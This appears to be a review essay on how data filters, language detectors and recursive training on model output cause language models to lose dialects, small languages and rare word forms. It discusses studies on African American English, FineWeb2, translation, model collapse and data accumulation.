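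The collections also draw on different sources, so the table does not isolate the effect of filters. To isolate it, Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and on an equal number that it rated as mainstream white American English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average, so they are more likely to remove AAE. Two of the other three use Wikipedia as the standard for good text. That is odd, because the first RedPajama was filtered for likeness to Wikipedia and has one of the lowest AAE shares.

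Text that the classifier labels as African American English (AAE) often has no features of it. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology judged 1,054 of the labelled texts from C4. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those it gave more than 90%. Many of the texts without AAE were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Others were in another minority variety, such as a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole.

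The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated to them, and some of the rest were companies' social media posts that imitated AAE to sell something. If these rates held for every labelled page in C4, only about 15 pages in 100,000 would contain AAE by a native speaker. The classifier also misses some AAE, and nobody has measured how much.

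The annotators also rated 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 as inappropriate for a model to write and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. They hardly agreed on either question, so both figures are unreliable.

These judgements weaken the test of the 16 filters more than they weaken the table. The test used texts that the classifier was confident about, and in C4 those were the texts where native speakers found AAE least often. Some filters may have been giving low scores to lists of rappers' names. The AAE texts were also about two thirds as long as the others, and Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both found that most such filters give longer texts higher scores.

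Deas and colleagues ran a second test with texts from known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the transcripts, and twelve were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The test had no standard English conversations or tweets for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters penalize dialect. The results do suggest that filters would keep everyday AAE more often than lyrics if it were online, but few such transcripts are available there.

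Filters very probably remove a larger share of African American English (AAE) than of standard English, and the C4 block list certainly removes a larger share of text that resembles AAE. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the dialect itself and how much to casual register, short length or swearing.

### How a detector overlooks a small language

Language detectors, which run before most of these filters, are simple programs because they have to process billions of pages. The most common ones learn which short sequences of letters are typical of each language, then pick the label that best fits the page and give a confidence score. In 2005 a researcher called the task "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction", as Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) recall in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*. This was fair for long documents in the large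 European languages.

The leading detectors have no label for some languages, including Louisiana Creole, which has a few thousand speakers. People who want to revive it write it on Facebook and Discord. When Dent and colleagues typed a Louisiana Creole sentence into Google Translate, it identified the language as Bambara, which is spoken in West Africa, and returned a garbled sentence about coffee.

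Detectors also miss some varieties of languages they usually recognize well. Lucy and colleagues found that one English detector was 2.4 times as likely to drop English-language websites from Eastern Asia as those from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. On others, the detector misclassified English sentences because they contained local names of people, places or products.

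For a small language that has a label, the main difficulty is its rarity. Dent and colleagues give the example of a text that fits a rare language a hundred times better than it fits English. If 40% of all texts are English and one in a million is in the rare language, English is still 4,000 times more probable. A detector that takes rarity into account will almost never choose the rare language. Developers therefore train detectors on more balanced samples, as if small languages were more common than they are, and the detectors then choose those languages too often.

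Suppose a detector scans 1 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in a small language. It finds 90% of them, or 9,000 pages. It also mislabels one in 10,000 of the other pages as that language, which adds about 100,000. Only 8% of the resulting collection of about 109,000 pages is in the right language, even though the detector labeled about 99.99% of all pages correctly.

Better detectors reduce the problem but do not remove it. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector with an average false alarm rate of 1.77 in 100,000 on a test covering 1,940 languages. At that rate, a billion pages would still produce almost 18,000 false matches, more than the 10,000 true pages that exist. The false matches are often in a larger related language, or are not language at all, such as badly converted PDFs and strings of emoji. Some of the true pages are machine translations.

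### What FineWeb2 does about it

Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb2, report that misidentified pages can make up more than 90% of the text collected for a small language with a large relative. They took two main measures against this.

Penedo and colleagues set the required detector confidence separately for each language. Earlier collections used one cut-off for every language, such as 0.7. Detectors are usually less sure about a language with close relatives, so a single cut-off discards more of its genuine text. Penedo and colleagues took the median confidence for each language, subtracted one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread), and kept the result between 0.3 and 0.9. To check the formula, they trained small models in nine languages on text selected with different cut-offs. The Arabic and Russian models did best with cut-offs above 0.8. The Swahili models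 did best at about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the supposedly Swahili text.

One filter for small languages uses lists of words that are common in one language and rare in all others. It counts a page as probable contamination if the page contains none of the words listed for its language. Most languages had very little contamination, but about a third of the 1,900 had more than 10%, and the filter removed the suspect pages from those. An audit of three small languages found that the share of correct pages rose by almost 30% in some cases.

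Word lists suit languages with a settled spelling. A short text in Swiss German, which has no written standard, could look like contamination because its spellings are not on the list. Penedo and colleagues found the lists too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so they kept a suspect page if its web address contained the language's name, its code or a related country ending. This exception would not protect a dialect post on a general forum. Measuring the share of correct pages does not detect the loss of genuine pages, because that share rises when a filter removes false pages, even if it removes some genuine ones too.

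The quality rules can remove a chat or a comment thread because it is unlike an encyclopaedia or scripture. To decide what counts as an unusual page, Penedo and colleagues mostly measured what was normal in each language's Wikipedia. Where a language had no Wikipedia, they used the texts that had trained the language detector, which for many small languages are largely religious.

### Web text and closely related languages

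Tests show that language detectors do worse on web pages than their makers' figures suggest. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked which lines of real web pages were in their language, covering 109 varieties and 373,230 lines. The researchers then tested eight detectors, using a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses text in a language or labels other text as that language. GlotLID, the detector behind FineWeb2, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, so messy web text does not account for all of the drop.

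GPT-5, a large model from 2025, did no better. It scored 66.6 on African languages, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID, although GlotLID's training data probably overlapped with some of the test texts.

The web score may be too high because existing detectors chose most of the pages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues relied on them because they couldn't ask volunteers to search the whole web for their language. Pages that those detectors missed were unlikely to be included. The volunteers also disagreed most often about Arabic. Of the 2,043 lines that received two different labels, 1,218 were labelled as two kinds of Arabic, such as Standard and Egyptian. A line can be correct in both, but the detectors must choose one.

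In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested which language detectors choose for sentences that native speakers or advanced students accepted as correct in both of two related languages. For example, *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem") is both Czech and Slovak. GlotLID labelled 83% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech, and OpenLID labelled 91% as Czech. For sentences shared by Portuguese and Galician, GlotLID chose Portuguese 97% of the time and Galician 2%. But a third detector, fastText, chose Slovak more often than Czech.

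These sentences averaged only six to eight words, and a full page usually contains something that identifies the language. But a Galician collection of short comments and messages built this way would lose ordinary sentences that are also good Portuguese and keep the ones that look most distinctively Galician.

Three of the four detectors also failed completely on Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian written in Latin letters, which some people use in informal messages. All four failed on Kazakh written in Arabic script.

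Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenLID-v3* that combining several detectors raised the share of correct labels but substantially reduced how much text they could find in low-resource languages. They also merged some closely related varieties that the detector kept confusing. This avoids wrong labels, but developers can no longer tell how much text they have in each one.

Meister and colleagues' detector needs less training text. With five example texts per language, it was right 69% of the time on a test of 235 languages. On 14 regional varieties, including Belgian French and Argentinian Spanish, it scored an average of 0.72 out of 1, against 0.53 for fastText. Some of that gain comes from Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, where fastText scored zero and the test had few examples. The detector did worse than a simpler baseline on the French varieties.

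Dent and colleagues argue that detectors should use the context of a text as well as its letters. Louisiana Creole is very rare on the web as a whole but common in a Discord group set up to teach it, so a detector given the source could reasonably treat the language as likely there. FineWeb2's exception for web addresses is a simple version of this idea. Using context would help most with varieties that have their own online communities.

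### Would the benchmarks notice a lost dialect?

The case for filtering is that it makes models better at the tasks developers test. Penedo and colleagues trained models with and without their quality filters in nine languages, and the models trained on filtered text scored higher in all nine. Models trained on FineWeb2 also beat models trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, in German, several passes over a small, strictly filtered set of texts worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture. Scores were still improving after seven passes. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends looser filtering, on the grounds that filters are useful for removing bad text and that a small "golden" selection lacks diversity.

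Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all of Common Crawl, unfiltered text could become the best choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, so developers still have a reason to filter below that scale.

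Minority varieties would benefit if unfiltered training became normal, but the benefit would be incidental. Mohri and colleagues judged their models by how well they predicted three collections: C4, whose makers had applied the block list; FineWeb-Edu, which has the lowest AAE share in the table; and a collection of model-written text. Deas and colleagues point out that popular English benchmarks, which draw on exam questions and video captions, are also unlikely to contain AAE. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not measure diversity.

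A filter could remove all AAE from the training text and barely change a model's average benchmark error. Suppose the model's prediction error on AAE rose by 0.56, the gap Yang measured between AAE and standard English. If AAE made up 0.07% of the test text, the average error would rise by about 0.0004. The best model in Mohri and colleagues' comparison had an average error of 3.37, so this increase would be too small to distinguish from noise, and a small improvement on standard English would more than cancel it.

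Penedo and colleagues have published FineWeb2 both before and after quality filtering, so researchers could measure the loss by training one model on each version and comparing the two on a test written in a dialect such as Egyptian Arabic.

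## What happens to rare forms when models train on model output?

Filters remove rare forms by discarding the pages that contain them, but recursive training can remove them even when no pages are discarded. A model never exactly reproduces the proportions of forms in its training text, and the next model learns the altered proportions. The changes come from chance, from settings that make a model favour probable words, and from errors in training. Experiments since 2019 have found words and constructions becoming rarer in model output in English, French and Spanish. They all used standard varieties, so the evidence for dialects is indirect.

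### Loss by chance

Suppose a form has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a model writes a text with 10,000 places where the form could appear. The probability that it never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If it is missing, and the next model learns only from this text and copies its proportions exactly, that model will give the form a probability of zero. The form then cannot return in later generations unless someone adds outside text that contains it.

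A form that survives the first round can still disappear later. If every generation writes a text of the same size, a form that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 73% chance of being gone after five generations and an 84% chance after ten. For a form that starts at 1 in 1,000, the chances are 4% and 18%.

Geneticists call this process *drift*. In a small population, a gene variant that only a few animals carry can disappear because those animals happen to leave no young. Drift has no preferred direction, so the total share of rare forms stays the same on average, but it is spread over fewer forms. In the example, the rare forms that survive ten generations are, on average, about six times as common as they were at the start.

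Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even if each model exactly copies the frequencies in its training sample, repeated sampling eventually leaves a single form. A form's chance of being the survivor equals its share at the start, so a dialect word used 5% of the time in place of its standard equivalent has a 95% chance of disappearing. With samples of 10,000, two equally common forms would compete for about 14,000 generations on average before one disappeared. In practice, chance threatens only forms that appear a handful of times in the training text.

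Small varieties have more forms that are likely to be missing from generated text. Suppose a developer generates 10 million words of Standard German and 100,000 words of the Saarbrücken dialect, and each variety has a word that its speakers use once in every 100,000 words. The Standard German word would appear about 100 times, while the dialect word would have a 37% chance of not appearing.

Real models do not copy their training text exactly, which can help a rare form as well as harm it. Because they build words from pieces, they can sometimes produce a form that their latest training text lacked. Developers also often start from a model already trained on human text, and that model may have kept the form.

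### Loss through sampling settings

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one. Developers usually adjust the probabilities first, because text is more reliable when the software avoids improbable choices. One adjustment is the *temperature*, T. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For a choice between two variants, this means

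new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.8 the exponent is 1.25. A variant that writers use 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Raising 0.111 to the power 1.25 gives 0.064, a share of 6.0%. If the next model learns these proportions exactly and also writes at T = 0.8, the share falls to 3.1%, and then to 1.4%, 0.5% and 0.1% over the next three generations.

The variant's decline speeds up, from a loss of 40% of its share in the first generation to about 74% of what remains in the fifth. Generating more text does not prevent this decline, although it does reduce losses caused by chance.

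Sampling at a temperature below 1 favours whichever variant is more common in the given context, even if it isn't the standard one. If dialect writers use a dialect word 60% of the time, five generations at T = 0.8 would raise its share to 78%. In a text that is clearly in the Saarbrücken dialect, *Grumbier* might well gain share from *Kartoffel*. Forms that dialect writers use only some of the time, including many features of AAE, are at risk. Models trained this way could end up writing an exaggerated dialect that uses the most common markers everywhere and drops the occasional ones.

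Another common setting is *top-p*, also called nucleus sampling. The software ranks the possible tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the five Swiss German spellings of "small" is one token and that their probabilities are 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. With p = 0.9, the first four add up to 95%, so the software never writes the fifth. The others rise to about 42%, 26%, 21% and 11%.

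If the next model learns these shares and uses the same setting, it keeps all four variants, because the first three add up to just under 90%. Repeated top-p sampling at 0.9 therefore stops removing variants once each remaining one has more than a tenth of the uses. A temperature below 1 restarts the removal, because it pushes the least common variant below a tenth again.

### Errors in training

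Even with unlimited text and unadjusted probabilities, the next model would not learn the proportions exactly. Shumailov and colleagues give two reasons. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when someone describes two separate groups of people with a single average height. Training can also settle on a poor fit even when the model could represent a better one.

These errors can raise or lower a form's share. Shumailov and colleagues argue that they often compound, because each generation of models learns the previous generation's mistakes as if they were facts about the language.

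### The first recursive experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also tested recursive training on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Then they had the model continue each 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, producing a model-written dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

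A model's *perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. On real Wikipedia text, perplexity was 115 before any training on the articles and 34 after training on the real ones. For models trained on generated text, it was 20 to 28 points higher than 34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

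Their proof is about forms lost by chance, but their experiment generated text with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation. This favours common forms much more strongly than sampling at a temperature of 0.8 does. Perplexity is an average over a whole test text, so it would barely change if a model lost one rare form. The researchers did not count rare words or constructions.

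Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with a growing amount that it would almost never have written. These improbable passages were accumulated errors. A model can therefore produce plenty of rare strings while losing the rare forms that people use, so counting unusual words may overstate how well a dialect has survived. Shumailov and colleagues note that improbable events often concern marginalised groups, but they did not test this.

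Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, studied variety in the language itself. They used a 350-million-parameter model and three English tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. The first model trained on human examples. Each of the next five started from a fresh copy of the same pretrained model and trained only on its predecessor's output.

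The table shows two of their measures. The first is the percentage of three-word sequences in a text that are distinct, and the second is a score from 0 to 100 for how much its sentences differ in grammatical structure.

| Measure and task | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different three-word sequences, news | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Different three-word sequences, abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
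| Different three-word sequences, stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Sentence structure, news | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Sentence structure, abstracts | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Sentence structure, stories | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |

The range of meanings hardly changed. The abstracts show how a frequent pattern takes over. Authors in this field often end an abstract with a link to their code, and by the fifth generation a model put five links in one abstract.

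Much of the loss came before any model was trained on model output. In stories, about four fifths of the drop in the variety of three-word sequences had already happened in the first model, which learned only from human stories. Guo and colleagues write that variety also fell fastest over the generations in stories, but this is true only of sentence structure. From the first model to the sixth, the variety of three-word sequences fell by 13% in stories, 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts.

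The sampling settings probably explain much of the decline. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 for stories. For news summaries they used a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.1, at which a model nearly always writes its most probable word. Because they chose the settings to suit each task, we cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the settings.

Guo and colleagues also tried a quality filter on the stories, discarding the fifth of the generated texts that a classifier rated least acceptable as English. The decline became much steeper. They explain that such filters tend to keep common and less inventive samples. A classifier that has learned the rules of standard English would presumably also reject *she be working*, though the experiment included no dialect text. Mixing in some fresh human stories slowed the decline only slightly.

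### Words that machine translation drops

Researchers in machine translation had seen a similar narrowing before ChatGPT existed. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, trained systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The systems then translated the English half of their own training text, which was an easy test because that text also included the correct French or Spanish version of every sentence.

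The French half of the training text contained 131,104 different words. A system built on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, never used 87,561 of them, or two thirds. An older type of system, which assembles translations from memorised phrases, left out about a third. Almost all the missing words were rare, and the neural systems, unlike modern systems, could only write whole words. Translations of ordinary words also became less varied. The human translators had translated *picture* into Spanish in many ways, including *imagen*, *visión* and *foto*. Every system used *imagen*, the most common, more often than they had, and never used the rarest options.

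Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a second set of systems on human-written French paired with machine translations of it into English. These systems failed to use about as many French words as the first set, slightly more in two types of system and slightly fewer in the third. The loss may have stayed about the same because the French they learned to write still came from people.

*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) repeated the test with systems that build words from pieces. The French noun for "president" changes with gender and number, and the table shows how often each form appeared.

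| Text | *président* | *présidents* | *présidente* | *présidentes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human French | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 |
| Older neural system | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 |

*Présidentes*, the word for a group of female presidents, disappeared from the output of both neural systems. This is unlikely to be chance, because a system that reproduced the human proportions would be expected to use the word eight times, and the probability of it never doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. These systems look for the most probable translation of the whole sentence, and the English word *presidents* rarely makes the feminine form the most probable. The singular *présidente* fell by more than half in every system, which cannot be chance either, because the human text used it 1,490 times.

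The Transformer kept more variety than the older neural system on most of the nine measures in the study, and translated better. Better models may therefore lose less variety, but even the best one lost some on every measure.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2026) builds a wider argument on these findings. Most concern about language loss focuses on whole languages disappearing, but this paper examines loss *within* languages, including large ones. All languages lose words, but speakers of thriving languages also add new ones. One estimate puts the growth of English vocabulary at more than 70% in fifty years. Vanmassenhove argues that people have reasons to invent and vary, such as showing that they belong to a group, whereas models drift towards whatever is probable. If models write a large share of all text, the losses could outweigh the gains.

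The paper cites *présidentes* as a form that vanished under repeated training, but the 2021 experiment passed the text through each system only once, so it shows that one model can drop a rare form at the first step. Nobody has tested whether the feminine singular would also disappear after several rounds, although the temperature arithmetic suggests that it would. Vanmassenhove also assumes that minority languages are harmed more than large ones, which is plausible, but these experiments did not examine it.

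Vanmassenhove accepts that some engineers would see the same change as useful standardisation. That may be right for a technical manual, where using one term for each thing helps the reader. That view does not fit *présidentes*, because no other French word has the same meaning. Dialect forms fall somewhere in between. *Kartoffel* and *Grumbier* name the same vegetable, but a listener learns something about the speaker from which word they choose.

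### Grammar over eleven generations

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, May 2026) is the most detailed study so far of which forms recursive training removes. Liu followed five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters over eleven generations, counting the original as the first. In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Liu did not return to a fresh copy each time, so losses could build up in the model itself.

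Liu tracked 17 features of English and gave each a *structural depth*, the number of nested grammatical relations it needs. Connectives such as *however* have depth 0, because a writer can add them to almost any sentence. Starting a sentence with *And* has depth 1. Questions and passives have depth 2, and the subjunctive, as in *if she were here*, has depth 3.

In GPT-2, the smallest model, connectives more than doubled and hedges such as *perhaps* rose by 44%, while question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. General measures of complexity also rose, with longer, more elaborate sentences and 10% more variety in the words within each 100-word stretch.

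This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that variety falls, but they counted words over much longer stretches of text. A model can vary its words within each short passage and still use the same ones in every passage. Vanmassenhove makes the related point that one model-written text may have a larger vocabulary than one human text, but texts by a thousand people still differ from each other more than a thousand of the model's outputs do.

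Liu's main claim is that depth is a better predictor than rarity of which features decline. Liu ranked the features by how quickly they grew or declined and compared this ranking with their depth and initial frequency. Across all five models, the correlation was 0.54 for depth and 0.23 for frequency, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text instead of its own output, the correlation with depth fell to 0.04, so the pattern comes from training on model output.

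The evidence for this claim is weaker than it appears from these numbers. A direct test of whether depth predicts better than frequency just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was not significant either (p = 0.14). Three shorter repeat runs of GPT-2 gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.18. The average change in each group also shows that the constructions did not decline in every model.

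| Model | Depth 0 (e.g. *however*) | Depth 1 (e.g. initial *And*) | Depth 2 (e.g. questions, passives) | Depth 3 (subjunctive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia, 410 million | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

The steep fall at depth 2 appears only in GPT-2. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, passives fell by half, but question marks rose by 44% and a sharp increase in parentheses raised the group's average. The largest model barely changed at depths 2 and 3. In all four models, simple connecting words and punctuation grew more than clause structures did.

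The comparison with rarity also provides little evidence about the rarest forms, because none of the features was very rare. The subjunctive, the rarest feature for which Liu gives a rate, appears about once in 4,000 tokens, or more than 180 times in each generation's 3,000 texts. A form that common almost never disappears by chance. A test of the rarity explanation would have to include words and spellings that appear only a few times.

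Liu's runs with other sampling settings help to separate the causes. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95. With unadjusted sampling, features of depth 2 still fell by 26.5% over five generations and the simpler ones by about 11%. Unadjusted sampling does not favour common forms, and chance is too weak to explain falls this large, so errors in training are the likely cause. With stricter settings, nearly all features declined, including the simplest ones. The sharp rise in connectives therefore depends on the settings, and developers who generate text differently might not see it.

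A change of register may explain part of the result. Liu started every text with one of 32 statements, and GPT-2's output drifted towards an essay style. Questions and exclamation marks are typical of conversation, and exclamation marks fell by 99% although they need no grammatical structure. When Liu removed both features from the comparison, the link with depth became slightly stronger, so register cannot explain everything. A model that turns every kind of writing into an essay is still losing registers, even if it keeps its command of English grammar.

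All five models are small by today's standards, the features are specific to English, and Liu added no human text in the main experiment. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for dialects, but if it does, single words such as *finna* or *Grumbier* should outlast grammatical markers such as habitual *be*.

### Losing a variety and losing its markers

A model can lose a variety, or keep it but use fewer and fewer of its dialect markers. Suppose 2% of a model's output is in AAE, and that output uses habitual *be* in 30% of the places where a speaker could. Recursive training might reduce the 2%, the 30% or both. A researcher who measures only the share of output in AAE would not notice if the model's AAE had become standard English with an occasional *ain't*.

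The language experiments described here all measure change within standard English, French or Spanish. They make it likely that dialect markers would become rarer too, because nothing in the mechanisms is specific to standard grammar. They don't measure how quickly a whole variety disappears from a model's output. That would require recursive training on a collection that contains some dialect, with a count of the dialect texts in each generation.

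In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) measured both kinds of loss, although with images rather than text. Their collection contained pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. In each round, a model trained on 72 real pictures and 56 generated by the previous model. They added random noise to the generated pictures before reusing them.

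After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the share of the most typical bags, those the classifier scored at least as high as the median real bag, had fallen to 57% of its original level. Without the noise, it fell to 82%. The noise had caused the classifier to label some T-shirts as bags and had made clear bags less clear.

Language identification could hide a loss in the same way. If a detector mistakes some standard text for a small variety, the variety's share of the collection can stay the same while sentences that speakers would recognise as typical become rarer. But the noise in this experiment was artificial, and no one knows how large the effect would be in text.

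Testing every mixture of real and generated data over many generations takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues forecast the result instead. They trained many models for a single generation each, with different numbers of rare examples, and recorded how much of each model's output was rare. They then calculated how probable each number of rare examples would be in the next training set, and chained these probabilities over six rounds. The forecast is the probability that the typical examples fall below half of their original share.

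In four tests on images, the forecasts differed from the observed failure rates by 3.1 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that a model copies the proportions in its training data, was off by 10.8 points. On artificial two-dimensional data, the forecasts were within 6 points for nine of ten model types. They were off by 16 points for the tenth, because its output kept drifting in ways that did not show up in a single generation.

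A developer could adapt this method to a dialect, but would first have to decide what counts as typical. For AAE, the developer might list constructions that native speakers choose, then count how often a model uses each one where a speaker could. Liu's results suggest that the list should include grammar as well as vocabulary, since the two may disappear at different speeds.

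## Does the loss continue when fresh human text is added?

Adding fresh human text keeps rare forms from disappearing, but models still use them less often than people do. Researchers disagree about how serious the remaining loss is. Some attribute model collapse to unrealistic experiments in which each model's output replaces all earlier text. Others argue that even a small share of model-written text does lasting damage, and that communities with little text online suffer first. They disagree partly because the first group mostly looks at a model's average error, while the second focuses on rare data and on how much a model improves with extra text.

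### Replacing old text or keeping it

Most of the recursive experiments on language used *replacement*, in which each model trained only on text written by the model before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with *accumulation*, in which developers keep the original text and add each model's output to it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as much text as the original collection contained.

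The table shows results for the smallest model tested, which has 9 million parameters. The loss is the average prediction error on TinyStories, so lower is better. The last column compares the tenth model's error with the first model's. It comes from a proof about linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

| Training text | Loss, first model | Loss, fourth model | Error of the tenth model in the proof |
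|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 10 times the first |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | 2.9 times |
| Original text plus all model output so far | 1.82 | 1.74 | 1.5 times |

With accumulation, the error in the proof follows the formula

error of the nth model = error of the first × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The text added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the collection, so its random errors are weighted by 1/*i* and their squares by 1/*i*². The 1/*i*² weights add up to no more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many models follow. This holds even though no one adds new human text and the original text shrinks to a tenth of the collection by the tenth model.

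The "original" stories in the language experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for young children, so they contained few rare words to lose. The bound also depends on the errors being random, because random errors partly cancel out. Sampling at a temperature below 1 produces errors that always reduce the less common variant's share. These errors add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly without limit.

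Suppose writers use a variant 10% of the time. Each model learns the exact proportions of the collection and writes at a temperature of 0.8, and developers add its output to the collection. The variant makes up 3.9% of the tenth model's training text and about 1% of the hundredth's. If each model's output replaced the collection instead, the variant's share would fall to 1.4% in three rounds, so accumulation greatly slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

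Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran one series at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours common words. With accumulation, the model's loss still fell slightly, from 1.82 to 1.75, while with replacement it rose to 5.82. A model's average error can therefore stay low even when its sampling strongly disfavours rare forms. The researchers did not count rare words, so the experiment doesn't show how many survived.

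Their experiment with photographs of faces did show such a loss. With accumulation, later models still generated both men and women but apparently no longer generated glasses and accessories. The final model could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph of someone wearing them. Similarly, a language model might understand a dialect word that it never writes.

Filtering can also undo the benefit of accumulation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that variety shrinks towards zero when developers add only the generated examples closest to a reference that covers just part of the real range. The loss is quick at first and slower later, and it happens even though the original data stay in the collection. The proof is about bell curves rather than text, but a quality filter that favours pages resembling Wikipedia selects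 in a similar way.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some define it as average error rising a little, catastrophically or without limit. Others define it as the output losing variety, rare examples or whole groups of examples. Another defines it as extra data no longer improving a model at the usual rate.

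Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image model's error doubling over five rounds and then levelling off. The first team called this collapse because the error had risen. The second, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, said that accumulation had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation experiments, and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Developers' disclosures about the Llama, GPT and Phi models support this. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed them in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* and found that developers reuse older collections and add newer web text. Developers have disclosed much less since 2023.

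Vu and colleagues think it is most realistic to assume that developers keep all the data but train on a fixed-size sample of it. This is worse for a small variety than training on everything, because the number of human pages falls as well as their share. If a language has 10,000 human pages and model-written text has made the whole collection ten times larger, a sample the size of the original collection contains only about 1,000 of those pages.

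Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long chance alone would take to reduce a language to a single form. The time grows with the amount of training text. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. But this is the time until only one form remains. Rare forms disappear much earlier, and many languages have far less text.

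They do expect models to lose rare data, although they can't say how much or how quickly, and they accept that the harm often falls on subgroups. As far as they know, researchers had linked accumulation only to average error, not to the loss of rare data. Their argument against catastrophe therefore doesn't settle whether models would lose dialects.

Averages over many training runs can also hide losses. Suppose 100 developers each train a series of models, starting from text in which writers use a certain word 1% of the time. If 99 series lose the word and one uses it every time, the average is still 1%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out more generally that developers care about the single series of models they train, and gives an example in which the final model loses all its diversity with probability one.

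### Can one percent of model-written text do harm?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove that, in regression, if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even as little as 1%, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. Larger models can make the problem worse, though extremely large ones may reduce it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning that a small proportion can be enough. *Context Collapse* (2026), which gives the figure as 0.1%, concludes that careful accumulation avoids catastrophe but that synthetic data still limit what a model gains from more text.

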